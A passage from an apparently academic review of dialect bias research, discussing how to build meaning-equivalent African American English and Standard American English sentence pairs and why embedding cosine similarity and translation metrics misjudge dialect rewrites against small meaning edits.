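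Sankoff and Thibault had already proposed a weaker requirement in 1981, that variants serve similar but not necessarily identical functions in conversation. Their evidence for a variable was what they called weak complementarity, where one form is more common in the social groups that use the other less. They took this pattern to show that speakers disregard whatever difference in meaning the forms might have. Researchers today concede that a difference may remain in some contexts, so they count only the contexts where the forms serve the same function. Christensen and Jensen note that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as the same function.

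Tagliamonte concludes that Lavandera was right about the original definition but that the field soon repaired it by accepting functional equivalence. This seems fair for the study of speech communities, because a linguist with thousands of examples can tolerate a few in which the forms are not quite interchangeable.

Weak complementarity is a fact about a community, so it cannot establish that a particular tweet has the same meaning as its translation. Weiner and Labov's restriction also fits poorly, because it sets aside inferences that bias experiments often elicit. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, prompted a model to complete a sentence about what a person who says the tweet tends to be, which required it to infer things that the tweet doesn't state.

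Experimenters could reduce differences in meaning between dialects by restricting the context. For example, adding "every Monday" to "I be late" and "I am late" mostly removes the difference between them, because it makes both sentences habitual.

### Four layers of meaning

Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2022) take up the dispute in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* because they needed pairs of equivalent sentences to test automatic measures of text quality. They acknowledge the objection that two utterances may be equivalent for some communicative purposes and not for others. Separating four layers of meaning helps to specify which purposes.

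The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it is true. Time and aspect concern when something happens and whether it is habitual, ongoing, or finished with a lasting result. Attitude is what the speaker implies about the event, such as annoyance or surprise, and emphasis is which part of the message stands out. Social meaning is what the choice of form conveys about the speaker, such as where she comes from or how formal she considers the situation.

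The layers overlap, since a change of aspect usually changes the truth conditions too. For example, "she is often late" can be true when "she is late" is false. Aspect is still worth treating as a separate layer, because a rewriter who would never drop a "not" can easily miss a change from a habit to a single event.

Attitude is hard to preserve even for people who know both dialects. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, had four AAE speakers rewrite AAE texts in SAE and asked them to keep the meaning and tone. The texts came from tweets, Reddit, song lyrics, interviews and focus groups. The team removed texts that the annotators judged to have no SAE counterpart, which left 346 of 372. In the remaining pairs, the AAE texts averaged 0.33 words from a list of offensive terms, and the SAE texts averaged 0.25.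 The list may include words that aren't offensive among AAE speakers, but the gap suggests that the rewriting softened the tone a little.

### Five features and their translations

The table applies the layers to five features of AAE grammar. (The sentences with "be", "done" and "come" are made-up illustrations.)

| AAE | Tempting SAE version | Better SAE version | What the tempting version changes |
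|---|---|---|---|
| He be working | He is working | He is usually working | Time and aspect: a habit becomes a current activity |
| She BIN married | She has been married | She has been married for a long time | Time and aspect: the marriage seems to be over |
| She done left | She did leave | She has already left | Aspect and emphasis: the lasting result gives way to insistence |
| I ain't done nothing like that before | I have done something like that before | I haven't done anything like that before | Truth conditions: a denial becomes an admission |
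| She come telling me I was late | She came and told me I was late | She had the nerve to tell me I was late | Attitude: the indignation disappears |

*Objectivity and commitment in linguistic science* (Labov, 1982) contains much of the description behind these glosses. It recounts a court case in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which a federal judge ruled in 1979 that the school board had to help teachers take account of the AAE their pupils spoke. One of those pupils, a boy in kindergarten, said "When it be raining, I be taking it to school." Habitual "be" marks the action as repeated and not tied to any particular time. Translating the sentence into SAE as "When it is raining, I am taking it to school" would be wrong and sound odd. "When it rains, I take it to school" works because the SAE simple present can express a habit by itself.

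"He be working" is harder to put into SAE. "He works" tends to suggest that he has a job, so a careful rewriter adds "usually". "He is usually working" keeps the habitual meaning, but readers may notice the extra word, whereas "be" is an ordinary, unstressed part of the AAE verb. "Usually" also hints at exceptions, and the sentence may sound like a complaint that he is never free. Hofmann and colleagues used "usually" in the SAE version when they tested habitual "be". That seems the right choice, since losing the habitual meaning would be worse, but some of the effect they measured could come from the adverb.

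Stressed "BIN" places the start of a situation, or a finished action, in what the speaker regards as the distant past, and implies that the situation or its effects still hold. SAE speakers tend to hear it as a shortened "has been", which without a time phrase suggests that they no longer hold. Labov reports an experiment by John Rickford, who asked people whether "She BIN married" gave them the idea that she was married now. Of the 25 Black subjects, 23 said yes, compared with 8 of the 25 white subjects.

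"For a long time" isn't always a good translation either. In *When Intuitions Fail*, Labov (1996) quotes exchanges that the linguist Elizabeth Dayton wrote down over four years in a Black neighbourhood of West Philadelphia. Asked whether she was mailing something, one woman answered, "No, I BIN mailed that. I mailed it last week." A week is long only compared with what the other person assumed. "I mailed that ages ago" captures her point but exaggerates the time, and "I already mailed that" is accurate but less emphatic.

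The stress that distinguishes "BIN" from an ordinary reduced "been" also usually disappears in writing. The tweet "she been married" could be either, and an SAE version has to pick one. Familiarity with AAE may not resolve the ambiguity. In a 1984 survey of more than 200 people, mostly students at the University of Pennsylvania, Black respondents said "still married" far less often than Rickford's subjects had, and less often than white respondents with many Black friends or schoolmates. Labov suspects that daily contact with the general American pattern had suppressed their intuitions.

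Completive "done" before a past-tense verb presents the action as finished and its result as still holding, so "She done left" means that she isn't here any more. Translating it as "She did leave" makes it sound like a reply to someone who denied it. "She has already left" is a better translation because it keeps the result, although "already" can suggest that she left sooner than expected.

"Done" also combines with "be", and Labov found a sentence with this combination that has no direct translation. Other uses do translate. "We be done washed all the cars" by the time someone gets back means "we will have washed" them. But the linguist John Baugh heard an angry father use the same form about a pool guard who had dunked his son. The father said that if the guard tried to touch the boy again, "I'll be done killed" him. "I will have killed him" puts the killing before the offence that provokes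 it. "I will kill him" gets the order right but loses the sense that the action is as good as complete.

The negative concord example comes from *Investigating Morphosyntactic Variation in African American English on Twitter* (Masis, Eggleston and colleagues, 2023). The "done" in it is the participle of "do". In AAE, as in many other dialects, "ain't" and "nothing" together express a single negation. A rewriter who treats the two negatives as cancelling out, as school grammar books recommend, turns a denial into an admission. Few human rewriters would make this mistake, but it would be serious in the mock trials.

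"Ain't" is more likely to cause trouble, because in AAE it can also mean "didn't". In recordings from four Harlem peer groups, speakers used it that way between 32% and 50% of the time. "She ain't like me" can therefore mean that she isn't like the speaker or that she didn't like him. Respondents to the 1984 survey were asked for every possible meaning of this sentence, and almost all gave the first while almost none gave the second. About half gave "doesn't like me", which Labov says nobody uses the sentence to mean. A crowd worker who sees a single tweet without context would probably interpret "ain't" the same way.

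Arthur Spears identified the "come" of indignation in 1980 and called it camouflaged because it looks like the ordinary verb of motion. In the table's example, the other person need not have moved at all. "Come" expresses the speaker's view that the person was out of line. "She had the nerve to tell me" makes this attitude explicit, perhaps too explicit, because a reader asked to rate the speaker's temper could base the rating on the open accusation.

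### When the grammar differs and the message doesn't

Other features are far easier to match in meaning across dialects. A second-grader at the Ann Arbor school said "My momma name is Annie", which has the same truth conditions, time and attitude as "My momma's name is Annie". Leaving out "is" also preserves the meaning. Labov's analysis of Harlem speech found that AAE speakers can drop the word only where speakers of other dialects can contract it. "She at work" thus corresponds to "She's at work", much as "shoppin'" corresponds to "shopping". The correct AAE counterpart of "He is working" is often "He working", and a rewriter who instead writes "He be working" to make the dialect more recognisable changes the meaning.

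To be safe, an experimenter could build pairs only from features like these. But Labov judged "be", "BIN" and "done" to be among the features that most sharply separate AAE grammar from other dialects, so texts without them may be a weak test of how a model treats AAE. A better compromise is to keep some of these distinctive features and choose contexts that make the meaning clear, such as "every Monday" with habitual "be".

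Linguists were slow to see how much these features mean. Labov writes that he and his colleagues had "badly underestimated" the semantic differences between AAE and other dialects until Black students who came to Pennsylvania in the early 1970s pointed them out. Linguists may also have had a political reason to be cautious about such differences. In the 1960s some educational psychologists claimed that Black children's speech lacked the means for logical thought, and Christensen and Jensen mention a widely recognised fear of attributing a cognitive deficit to a group because it expresses some meaning less often.

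Speakers of both dialects can talk about habits. AAE has a single unstressed word for this, "be", and SAE speakers use the simple present or an adverb. Saying that "He be working" has no perfect one-sentence counterpart in SAE doesn't mean that SAE speakers can't explain it, or that AAE speakers can't explain SAE sentences.

### Equivalent for what?

If perfect counterparts are rare, an experimenter needs a standard that real pairs can meet. A reasonable standard is that the two versions must agree in everything relevant to the judgement being asked for. A pair is equivalent for a given judgement if a reader who fully understands both dialects, and doesn't count the dialect itself for or against the writer, would give the same answer to both versions.

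By this standard, the same pair can pass in one experiment and fail in another. "He be working" and "He is working" are equivalent for judging whether the text mentions work, but not for judging whether the man is hard-working. The AAE version describes a regular habit, while the SAE version may describe one afternoon, so the fair reader would think somewhat better of him after reading the AAE version.

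The layers of meaning that matter also depend on the judgement requested. In reasoning problems like those Yang used, the rewriter has to preserve every quantity and condition, but losing a hint of annoyance won't change the right answer. In sentiment classification the annoyance matters most, so removing a sad face, as Groenwold's rules required, is a serious loss. Judgements about reliability depend on grammatical aspect, and verdicts depend on what the defendant admits.

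Open-ended questions about character require the closest match in meaning, because almost anything in a tweet can affect whether its writer seems lazy, rude or intelligent, even the slight emphasis added by "usually". Unfortunately, many dialect bias experiments ask this kind of question. An experiment that asked a narrower question, such as whether the writer should get a refund, could safely include more pairs that don't match exactly.

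The fair reader is imaginary, and people may disagree about what she would conclude. But that disagreement is easier to settle than one about whether two sentences "mean the same", because it concerns particular inferences. A researcher can ask fluent speakers whether a sentence implies that the woman is often late or only late today.

### Why social meaning has to differ

The standard necessarily leaves out social meaning. Eckert's *Variation, meaning, and social change* treats social meaning as part of the design of language, something that lets people "say things without putting them into words". If an SAE version conveyed exactly what the AAE version conveys about its writer, a reader could not tell that the writers spoke different dialects, and the experiment would have nothing to vary.

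So a bias experiment can't show that a model judged the same message in two ways, if "message" includes everything that a form conveys. It can support the narrower claim that the model gave different judgements of two texts that differ in what their form conveys about the writer but agree in every other respect relevant to the question. This still matters. If a juror hears two defendants give the same account and doubts the one who sounds Black, his verdict is at fault because he is responding to social meaning.

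The narrower claim does make it harder to say what the model is reacting to, because AAE is associated with region and rurality as well as race. Masis and colleagues measured 18 grammatical features in 224 million tweets with known locations and combined them into a score for general use of AAE. Among census tracts where 15% to 25% of residents were African American, the average score was 2.62 in the rural South and 0.43 in the urban Northeast. A model that penalises a text dense with these features could be reacting to a rural or Southern association as well as a racial one, and the matched pair alone cannot show which.

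Speakers also use dialect to make a point. Deas and colleagues cite work by Jessi Grieser, one of their co-authors, on African American speakers who use AAE grammar when they discuss race-related issues, which subtly draws attention to race without naming it. If a model infers from this grammar that race matters to what the speaker is saying, it has interpreted the speaker correctly and shouldn't be called prejudiced for it. It is much harder to see how the same choice of grammar could justify calling the speaker lazy or finding them guilty.

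Whether a response to social meaning is unfair therefore depends on the question too. If someone asks a model where a writer probably grew up, dialect is legitimate evidence, and a good guesser should give different answers for AAE and SAE. If the question is whether the writer is guilty, dialect should not affect the answer. Hiring is less clear. An employer looking for a copy editor has a reason to care about written SAE, but a tweet in AAE is poor evidence that its writer can't write SAE, since many people use both and few write tweets the way they write at work. To show that a gap between AAE and SAE is unfair for that job, an experimenter has to argue that it is larger than such weak evidence could justify. That argument is much easier to make for a cleaning job, where written SAE hardly matters.

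## What besides meaning changes the similarity score?

Cosine similarity can understate or overstate how close two versions of an utterance are in meaning. Versions that mean the same may score low because the encoder handles one of them badly, or because its vectors encode dialect and register as well as meaning. An experimenter who filters by the score will then discard valid pairs, probably those with the most African American English (AAE) in them. The filter may also keep pairs that differ in meaning, because versions that share most of their words can score high.

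Most tests of these errors use standard written text, so applying their results to AAE requires some inference. The main exceptions are a benchmark that includes Groenwold's tweets and a study of Arabic dialects.

### Rare spellings and unfamiliar English

When an encoder averages its token vectors, every token has equal weight, so a word that the tokenizer splits into three tokens counts three times. If "finna" is three tokens in an eight-word tweet and every other word is one, "finna" supplies three of the ten vectors, or 30% of the average. A common one-token word in its place would supply 12.5%.

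The pieces can also be misleading. A tokenizer might cut "chattin" into "chat" and "tin", and "tin" appears in the encoder's training data mostly in texts about cans and metal. The encoder's layers can learn to correct for this, but a rare spelling provides few examples to learn from. This probably explains part of Yang's result, in which scrambling the capitals lowered the score by more than 0.2 although every letter stayed in place. It is still an inference that the same thing happens with AAE spellings. A researcher could test this by checking whether the score falls as the number of pieces per word rises, using pairs that fluent speakers accept.

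Encoders probably see little AAE in training, and the usual sources of training pairs are unlikely to match much of it with SAE. The variety of English in the training text can affect even the embeddings of words that everyone spells alike. In *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces*, Dunn (2023) trained separate word embeddings on English from North America, Europe, Africa and South Asia, using a billion words of web pages and tweets for each region, and compared the 50 nearest neighbours of each of 16,812 words. Because training is partly random, Dunn repeated it five times per region on reshuffled text. On average, a word kept 71.5% to 74.1% of its neighbours between two runs on the same region, but only 19.7% to 26.8% between runs on different regions. Between North America and Europe, "twelve" kept 77% of its neighbours and "posh" kept none.

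An encoder trained mostly on one variety will therefore tend to place words according to how speakers of that variety use them. It is less clear how far this applies to AAE. Dunn compared regions, whose texts also differ in topic, and used an older kind of embedding that gives each spelling the same vector in every sentence. Dunn leaves open whether newer encoders differ in the same way. Function words such as "of" and "and" were also among the most stable. But some of the most important differences in AAE are in small words like "be" and "done", and a single vector for "be" could not separate the habitual use from the others.

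### Dialect and register in the vector

Suppose that the encoder does understand both versions. Its vectors may still differ, because they also record how a text is written.

Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of this in *IDIOLEX*, using sentences translated into 25 Arabic city dialects and Modern Standard Arabic. As a baseline for their own model, they averaged the vectors from E5, a widely used similarity encoder, for each variety and assigned each test sentence to the variety with the nearest average. This method put 17% of the sentences in the right variety, where guessing would get about 4%. That is poor accuracy for detecting dialects, but E5's vectors must contain some information about dialect, because the same messages appear in every variety and topic can hardly explain the result.

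Their own model instead gives high similarity to sentences that are alike in style and dialect, whatever they are about. On random pairs of Reddit sentences, its scores correlated with E5's at only 0.09 in Spanish and 0.19 in Arabic, so in both languages one score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. This suggests that style has little effect on a semantic score, at least when the sentences are about different things. But most of the variation in E5's scores for random pairs comes from topic. In a matched pair the topic is the same, so style could account for more of the difference between a score of 0.95 and one of 0.85.

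Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested how well embeddings from 40 models capture style. Their dialect data include Groenwold's tweets, machine-written versions of benchmark questions in five dialects, and example sentences from 53 varieties of English. Semantic encoders, which are trained to capture meaning, scored 22 to 27 out of 100 on dialect, and models trained to capture style scored 27 to 57. Models such as BERT, which learn to predict missing words and have no training in similarity, scored 38 to 46. Many semantic encoders are built from such models, so similarity training probably reduces the effect of dialect on the embeddings.

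One of the benchmark's tasks asks the model to match texts by style when a distractor has the same topic but a different style. Nearly all the semantic encoders were right only about 5% of the time. Guessing would be right one time in six, since there are two texts to place and one distractor. An encoder of this kind will almost always place an AAE tweet nearer to its SAE version than to an unrelated AAE tweet, which makes it useful for checking whether the pairs in a spreadsheet are misaligned.

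The embeddings still contain information about style, though. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recover features of a text from its embedding, such as which fifth of the collection it falls into when texts are ranked by number of verbs. The classifiers were right 43% to 49% of the time with three semantic encoders and 58% with the best model of any kind, compared with 20% for guessing. Topic outweighs style when the two conflict, but they don't conflict in a matched pair.

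Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, tried to measure how much style moves embeddings when the topic stays the same. They took 73 texts from each of two French books, in French and in English translation. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells a small quarrel on a bus in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Novels in Three Lines* reports many news items in a single ironic style. GPT-4o then rewrote the bus stories in Fénéon's style and the news items in Queneau's styles, and the team measured how spread out each set's embeddings were in twelve models.

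Varying the topic scattered the texts more than varying the style did, with nine of the twelve models in French and eleven in English. With every model, the news items were also more scattered in varied styles than in one style. The bus stories are closer to matched pairs, and in English they were less scattered in varied styles than in one style with seven models. The prompts may partly explain this. In English, GPT-4o had to fit each rewritten bus story into fewer than 30 words and may have kept different details each time. The French prompt set no limit, and only four models showed the same reversal. Style does seem to move embeddings, but the distances come from a two-dimensional map of the embeddings and can't be converted into cosines, so they don't show how many hundredths a change of dialect should take off the similarity score.

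Differences in register cause the same problem, even within one dialect. For the benchmark, Rivera Soto and colleagues had a language model make casual messages more formal in steps. In their example, "Lol your always so convincing" ends up as "You are consistently persuasive", which shares no words with the original, though few people would say the message has changed much. Groenwold's workers had to write in the English used in formal contexts, so register probably accounts for some of the distance between their tweets and the originals.

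Casual writing may not shift every embedding in the same direction, in which case one could not remove its effect by subtracting a single shift. *Unveiling Semantic Information in Sentence Embeddings* (Zhang, Burian and colleagues, 2024) examined how embeddings moved when 126 Czech sentences were rewritten thousands of times in different tenses and styles. Rewrites into the past or the future tended to move the embedding in similar directions, while colloquial rewrites moved it in scattered directions. However, some of the colloquial rewrites also changed the content. For example, "Four members of my family lost their lives" became "Almost my whole family died there", which changes the number of people who died.

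The similarity score also depends on which layer of the encoder the vectors come from. In *From Semantics to Style*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained small add-ons for two encoders on 21 datasets of sentence pairs and triplets. They found that many style cues are easiest to recover from the early and middle layers, and meaning from the later ones. This is a reason to prefer the last layers when controlling for meaning.

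### Why shared words keep the score high

A crude encoder could give each word a fixed vector at right angles to every other word's and average the vectors in each sentence. Two ten-word sentences that differ in one word would then have a cosine of 0.9, whichever word differs. A perfect paraphrase with no words in common would score 0. Adding one word to a sentence of n words would give a cosine of √(n/(n+1)) with the original, which is 0.91 for five words and 0.98 for twenty, so adding "not" changes the score less in longer sentences.

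Real encoders do much better, because their layers adjust each word to its context and training makes the embeddings of paraphrases more similar. But the training method described earlier mainly contrasts a sentence with other sentences' partners, which are usually about something else. An encoder can tell those apart by their vocabulary, so ignoring a "not" rarely increases the training loss. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training for similarity reduces the influence of shared words but doesn't remove it. Sentences that look alike but mean different things still get inflated scores.

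The STS Benchmark contains the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human raters put their similarity at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, negated the first sentence and compared the scores from nine encoders. Eight scored the first sentence as more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored both pairs at 0.95.

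The polar bear example is a bad case, but not an isolated one. Cao negated sentences throughout the benchmark's training data, and each negation had a cosine between 0.6 and 1 with its original. Among pairs that human raters had judged fully or nearly equivalent, the original was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in only 77% of cases. These encoders scored negations roughly the same as paraphrases rated one step lower, where some important information differs or is missing.

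*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of edits on 29 encoders. A program turned each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one thing in the graph, and turned the graph back into a sentence. Another model discarded every result that did not clearly contradict the original. Two annotators checked 200 of the remaining sentences and agreed that nearly all had changed in meaning. For each edit, the table gives the share of cases where the altered sentence scored at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase did.

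| Edit | Altered sentence scored as high or higher |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Add a negation | 29.2% |
| Swap the roles (the snake bites the tiger) | 20.8% |
| Remove a detail | 10.3% |
| Use a more general word | 8.7% |

How often this happens depends heavily on the paraphrase. Li and colleagues used one set of paraphrases that mostly rearrange the original's words (average word similarity 0.9) and another with less similar wording (average 0.4). The encoder LaBSE had a combined accuracy score of 0.97 on the first set and 0.54 on the second. Even the best encoder overall, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

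Which edits are hardest to detect seems to vary. *ALEE* (2026) applies a similar test in many languages and finds that negation was consistently the easiest edit to detect, while swapped roles and opposites were harder. All the models failed on a fair number of items. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an encoder that detects one kind of edit will detect another, or that a ranking from one test will hold in her data.

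The evidence on tense is much weaker. Li and colleagues' graphs leave out much of what tense and aspect express, so their method cannot isolate changes in either. In the Czech sentences, past and future rewrites were easy to identify from the embeddings, but a method that used only word weights did about as well. The rewriters had often added phrases like "in those days", so the embeddings may reflect those phrases rather than the verb.

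### Holding the number of shared words equal

All these comparisons vary meaning and wording at once, because a negated sentence keeps nearly all the words of the original and a good paraphrase may keep few. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of cosine cut-offs in software agents, separates the two. It measures overlap as the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Sentences that reversed the original had an average overlap of about 0.72 with it, and faithful full rewrites had about 0.06. In all 180 comparisons, the rewrite moved the embedding farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

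When the design balanced the overlap, most comparisons gave the opposite result, with reversals moving the embedding further than faithful restatements in 29 of 36. Current encoders evidently do respond to negation, but in ordinary text their stronger response to rewording masks it. Even in the balanced design, the score did not reliably distinguish restatements from reversals. The probability that a faithful restatement would score higher than a reversal ranged from 0.44 to 0.815 across encoders and tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

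*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simpler safeguard: comparing each inserted "not" with a harmless insertion of the same size. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a 44-word sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating one version instead gave 0.98. Without that comparison, a researcher might take the 0.98 as proof that the sentences mean the same thing.

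### When the wrong translation shares more words

None of these tests includes habitual "be" or negative concord, so what follows is inference. Word overlap at least shows in which direction shared words would shift the similarity score. The table gives the overlap for the AAE sentences discussed earlier, with stressed "BIN" spelled "been", as it often is in tweets.

| AAE sentence | Overlap with wrong SAE version | Overlap with better SAE version |
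|---|---|---|
| He be working | 0.50 (He is working) | 0.40 (He is usually working) |
| She been married | 0.75 (She has been married) | 0.38 (She has been married for a long time) |
| She done left | 0.20 (She did leave) | 0.40 (She has already left) |
| I ain't done nothing like that before | 0.56 (I have done something like that before) | 0.56 (I haven't done anything like that before) |
| She come telling me I was late | 0.50 (She came and told me I was late) | 0.42 (She had the nerve to tell me I was late) |

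The wrong version has the advantage in three of the five. A careless rewriter swaps one small word for another, while a careful one often has to add words to express what AAE grammar expresses with one, and each added word lowers the overlap. "She done left" is the exception because the wrong version also changes the main verb.

Habitual "be" looks like the riskiest case. To rank "He is usually working" above "He is working" as a match for "He be working", an encoder must have learned that "be" before an "-ing" verb marks a habit, and must give that more weight than the extra word "usually". An encoder trained mostly on SAE is more likely to treat "be" as an odd form of "is". In a full tweet, the two SAE versions may differ by one word in twenty, and both could easily score above 0.95.

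For negative concord, as in the balanced design of the agent audit, word overlap doesn't give either version a higher score. The score then depends on whether the encoder represents "ain't" and "nothing" as a single denial. It probably has some basis for doing so, since many songs and informal web pages use the construction in other dialects, but the audit's results suggest that this isn't reliable. An experimenter can at least test the three versions of each sentence on her own encoder, which takes a few minutes.

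Yamauchi and Aizawa give an example of the same imbalance in plain English. The sentences in one pair differ in wording, and those in the other differ in grammatical subject. Most people would say the second pair differs more in meaning, but the difference in wording affected the encoder's score more.

### Length, frequency and the geometry of the cosine

The score can be influenced by things that have little to do with the particular pair, such as the part that an encoder's vectors have in common. This common part raised the scores of unrelated sentences in Nayeem and Rafiei's spelling study, and its size depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that the average cosine between random Reddit comments was 0.11 with mpnet and 0.52 with BGE, both trained for similarity, and 0.92 with DeBERTa, which was not.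 One direction out of DeBERTa's hundreds accounted for 99.9% of its average.

Length changes this floor. Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10 words, then to its first 20, and so on, and compared the comments with one another at each length. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

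These cosines are between different comments, so they don't show that longer matched pairs score higher, but they do affect how to interpret a given score. With BGE, a cosine of 0.8 is 64% of the way from the floor (the score for unrelated texts) to 1 for ten-word texts, but only 48% of the way for 150-word texts. Applying one cut-off to both tweets and long posts would therefore be stricter on the tweets. An experimenter should at least compute the floor separately for each length.

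An earlier study by Liu found that conservative comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, and liberal ones much less so. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained.

One remedy is to centre the embeddings by subtracting their average vector from each one, then rescale the results to length 1. But rescaling can magnify small differences between texts close to the average, because the subtraction leaves them with short vectors. Liu and Shu tried this remedy on stories from an experiment in which writers who had received an idea from an AI wrote stories more similar to one another. After centring and rescaling, the effect reversed with all three encoders. In a dialect study, centring on a pool of mostly SAE text and then rescaling might magnify small differences between the SAE versions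 while leaving the AAE versions largely unaffected.

Word frequency can also distort cosine similarity, according to Zhou and colleagues (2022), whom Liu and Shu cite. Rare AAE spellings might therefore affect the score, but a researcher would have to measure the size and direction of any effect on dialect pairs.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) make the more basic criticism that the cosine can depend on training choices unrelated to similarity. They analysed simple linear models like those that recommend films. Such a model gives each user and each film a vector and predicts interest from the dot product of the two. Multiplying the first number in every film's vector by 10 and dividing the first number in every user's vector by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the angles between films. For example, the earlier vectors u = (3, 4) and w = (4, −3), whose cosine is 0, become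 (30, 4) and (40, −3), whose cosine is 0.98. With one common penalty on large values, training does not determine this scaling, so the cosines between films are arbitrary.

The argument applies less directly to sentence encoders, because the usual training adjusts the cosine itself. It is more worrying for averaged hidden states from models trained to predict text, like those in Nayeem and Rafiei's study. Even in a sentence encoder, training constrains the cosine only for the kinds of pairs the developers supplied, which probably included little AAE.

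## Does a change of dialect lower the score more than a change of meaning?

Changes in dialect and changes in meaning can both lower a similarity score. To find out which lowers it more, a researcher can rewrite a sentence in another dialect and, separately, make a small change to the original's meaning, such as replacing "late" with "early". She then checks which version scores as more similar to the original.

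Sun and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal test for the automatic measures that researchers use to grade machine translation. Those measures are related to sentence encoders but not identical to them, and the main results date from 2022 and 2023, so they are historical evidence about what can go wrong.

### Strict and relaxed robustness

Let m be a measure that scores a text, usually against some fixed reference, and let y and y′ be texts in different dialects that mean the same. Under the strict definition, m is dialect-robust if

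m(y) = m(y′)

for every such pair. A difference in the third decimal place is enough to fail. If the reference is the SAE text itself, that text has a cosine of 1, so its AAE version would need a cosine of 1 too.

Sun and colleagues therefore propose a relaxed definition. Let φ be a procedure that takes a text and produces altered versions, written ỹ, whose meaning differs from the original. If m now compares two texts, it is dialect-robust relative to φ when

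m(y, y′) > m(y, ỹ)

for every pair and every altered version. The dialect rewrite may lose some similarity, as long as it loses less than any of the edits that change the meaning. For sentence embeddings, m would be the cosine.

In their example, a US English sentence contains "as recently as April". The Indian English version has "recently only in April", where "only" emphasises the date and doesn't exclude other months. The altered version changes the month, giving "as recently as May". A robust measure has to place the Indian English version closer to the original, even though the altered version has a higher word overlap with the original phrase (0.50 versus 0.40). A model that has seen little Indian English may also interpret "only" in its usual American sense and so treat the faithful version as a different claim.

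A measure fails the definition if it gets even one item wrong. The success rate is the share of items on which a measure ranks the dialect rewrite above the small meaning edit, so it shows how far the measure falls short.

### Three languages, five measures

The English items came from 148 pairs of Indian and US English sentences. LaMDA, a Google language model, made the edits by replacing, inserting or deleting a word or phrase, after seeing five examples of each kind. A researcher checked by hand that the meaning had changed, and 115 usable items remained.

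For Portuguese and Mandarin, Sun and colleagues used English sentences that people had translated into two dialects: Brazilian and European Portuguese, or mainland and Taiwanese Mandarin. They made an altered version of each by editing the English sentence with LaMDA and translating the result with Google Translate. This gave 1,415 items in Portuguese and 1,252 in Mandarin.

| Measure | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
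|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Prism | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| YiSi | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| chrF | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share, and chrF counts the character sequences. The other three use neural networks. BLEURT was trained on people's ratings of translations and Prism on generated paraphrases, while YiSi compares vectors from a multilingual version of BERT. YiSi is therefore the closest of the five to an embedding check. On Portuguese, it ranked the altered sentence higher nearly two-thirds of the time.

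Guessing would give 0.5, and on English no measure did significantly better. With only 115 items, BLEURT would have had to score the dialect version above the altered sentence on about 67 of them (58%) to reach significance, even before correcting for testing several measures. On the larger sets, BLEURT's 0.59 is well above chance, but it scored the altered sentence at least as high as the dialect version on about four items in ten, so it would be a poor filter for matched pairs.

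A success rate ignores the size of each win, so Sun and colleagues also fitted a regression to each measure's scores:

scoreᵢⱼ = θᵢ + βⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is how high item i tends to score regardless of condition, and βⱼ is the average effect of condition j, such as a dialect rewrite or a meaning edit. For every existing measure except BLEURT, dialect rewrites scored lower on average than meaning edits in at least one language.

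Sun and colleagues also checked that the measures could detect the edits. With every measure, a machine translation of the original English sentence scored higher, on average, than a machine translation of the edited one. They conclude that the measures have trouble specifically with dialect. This seems a little hasty for Portuguese and Mandarin, where the dialect comparison sets one human translation against another, because two people can word a sentence quite differently even in the same dialect. A second human translation into Brazilian Portuguese would have shown how much of the drop in score came from ordinary rewording. The English items avoid this problem because their rewrites introduce particular dialect features, and the success rates are still close to chance.

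### What a pass or a fail means for a matched pair

Sun and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient. Their edits barely change the wording but greatly change the meaning, so a measure that fails on them is not robust. Passing is much weaker evidence, because nobody can try every possible edit and subtle edits are hard to tell apart from dialect differences. An encoder that distinguishes April from May may still rate "He be working" as closer to "He is working" than to "He is usually working".

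There is a second reason why a pass is not enough. The test compares scores within one item, but a threshold filter applies the same cut-off to all of them. Suppose an encoder gives these cosines:

| | Dialect rewrite | Small meaning edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The encoder passes on both sentences, so its success rate is 100%. But any cut-off low enough to accept the dialect rewrite of the first sentence would also accept the meaning edit of the second.

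An encoder could also fail the test and still make a good filter. Suppose a change of dialect always lowers the score by 0.10, a meaning edit always lowers it by 0.05, and the two reductions add up. A faithful AAE version then scores 0.90 and an edited SAE sentence 0.95, so the encoder fails on every item. But the filter is applied only to pairs that differ in dialect. Among those, the faithful ones score 0.90 and the unfaithful ones 0.85, so a cut-off of 0.87 would separate them perfectly.

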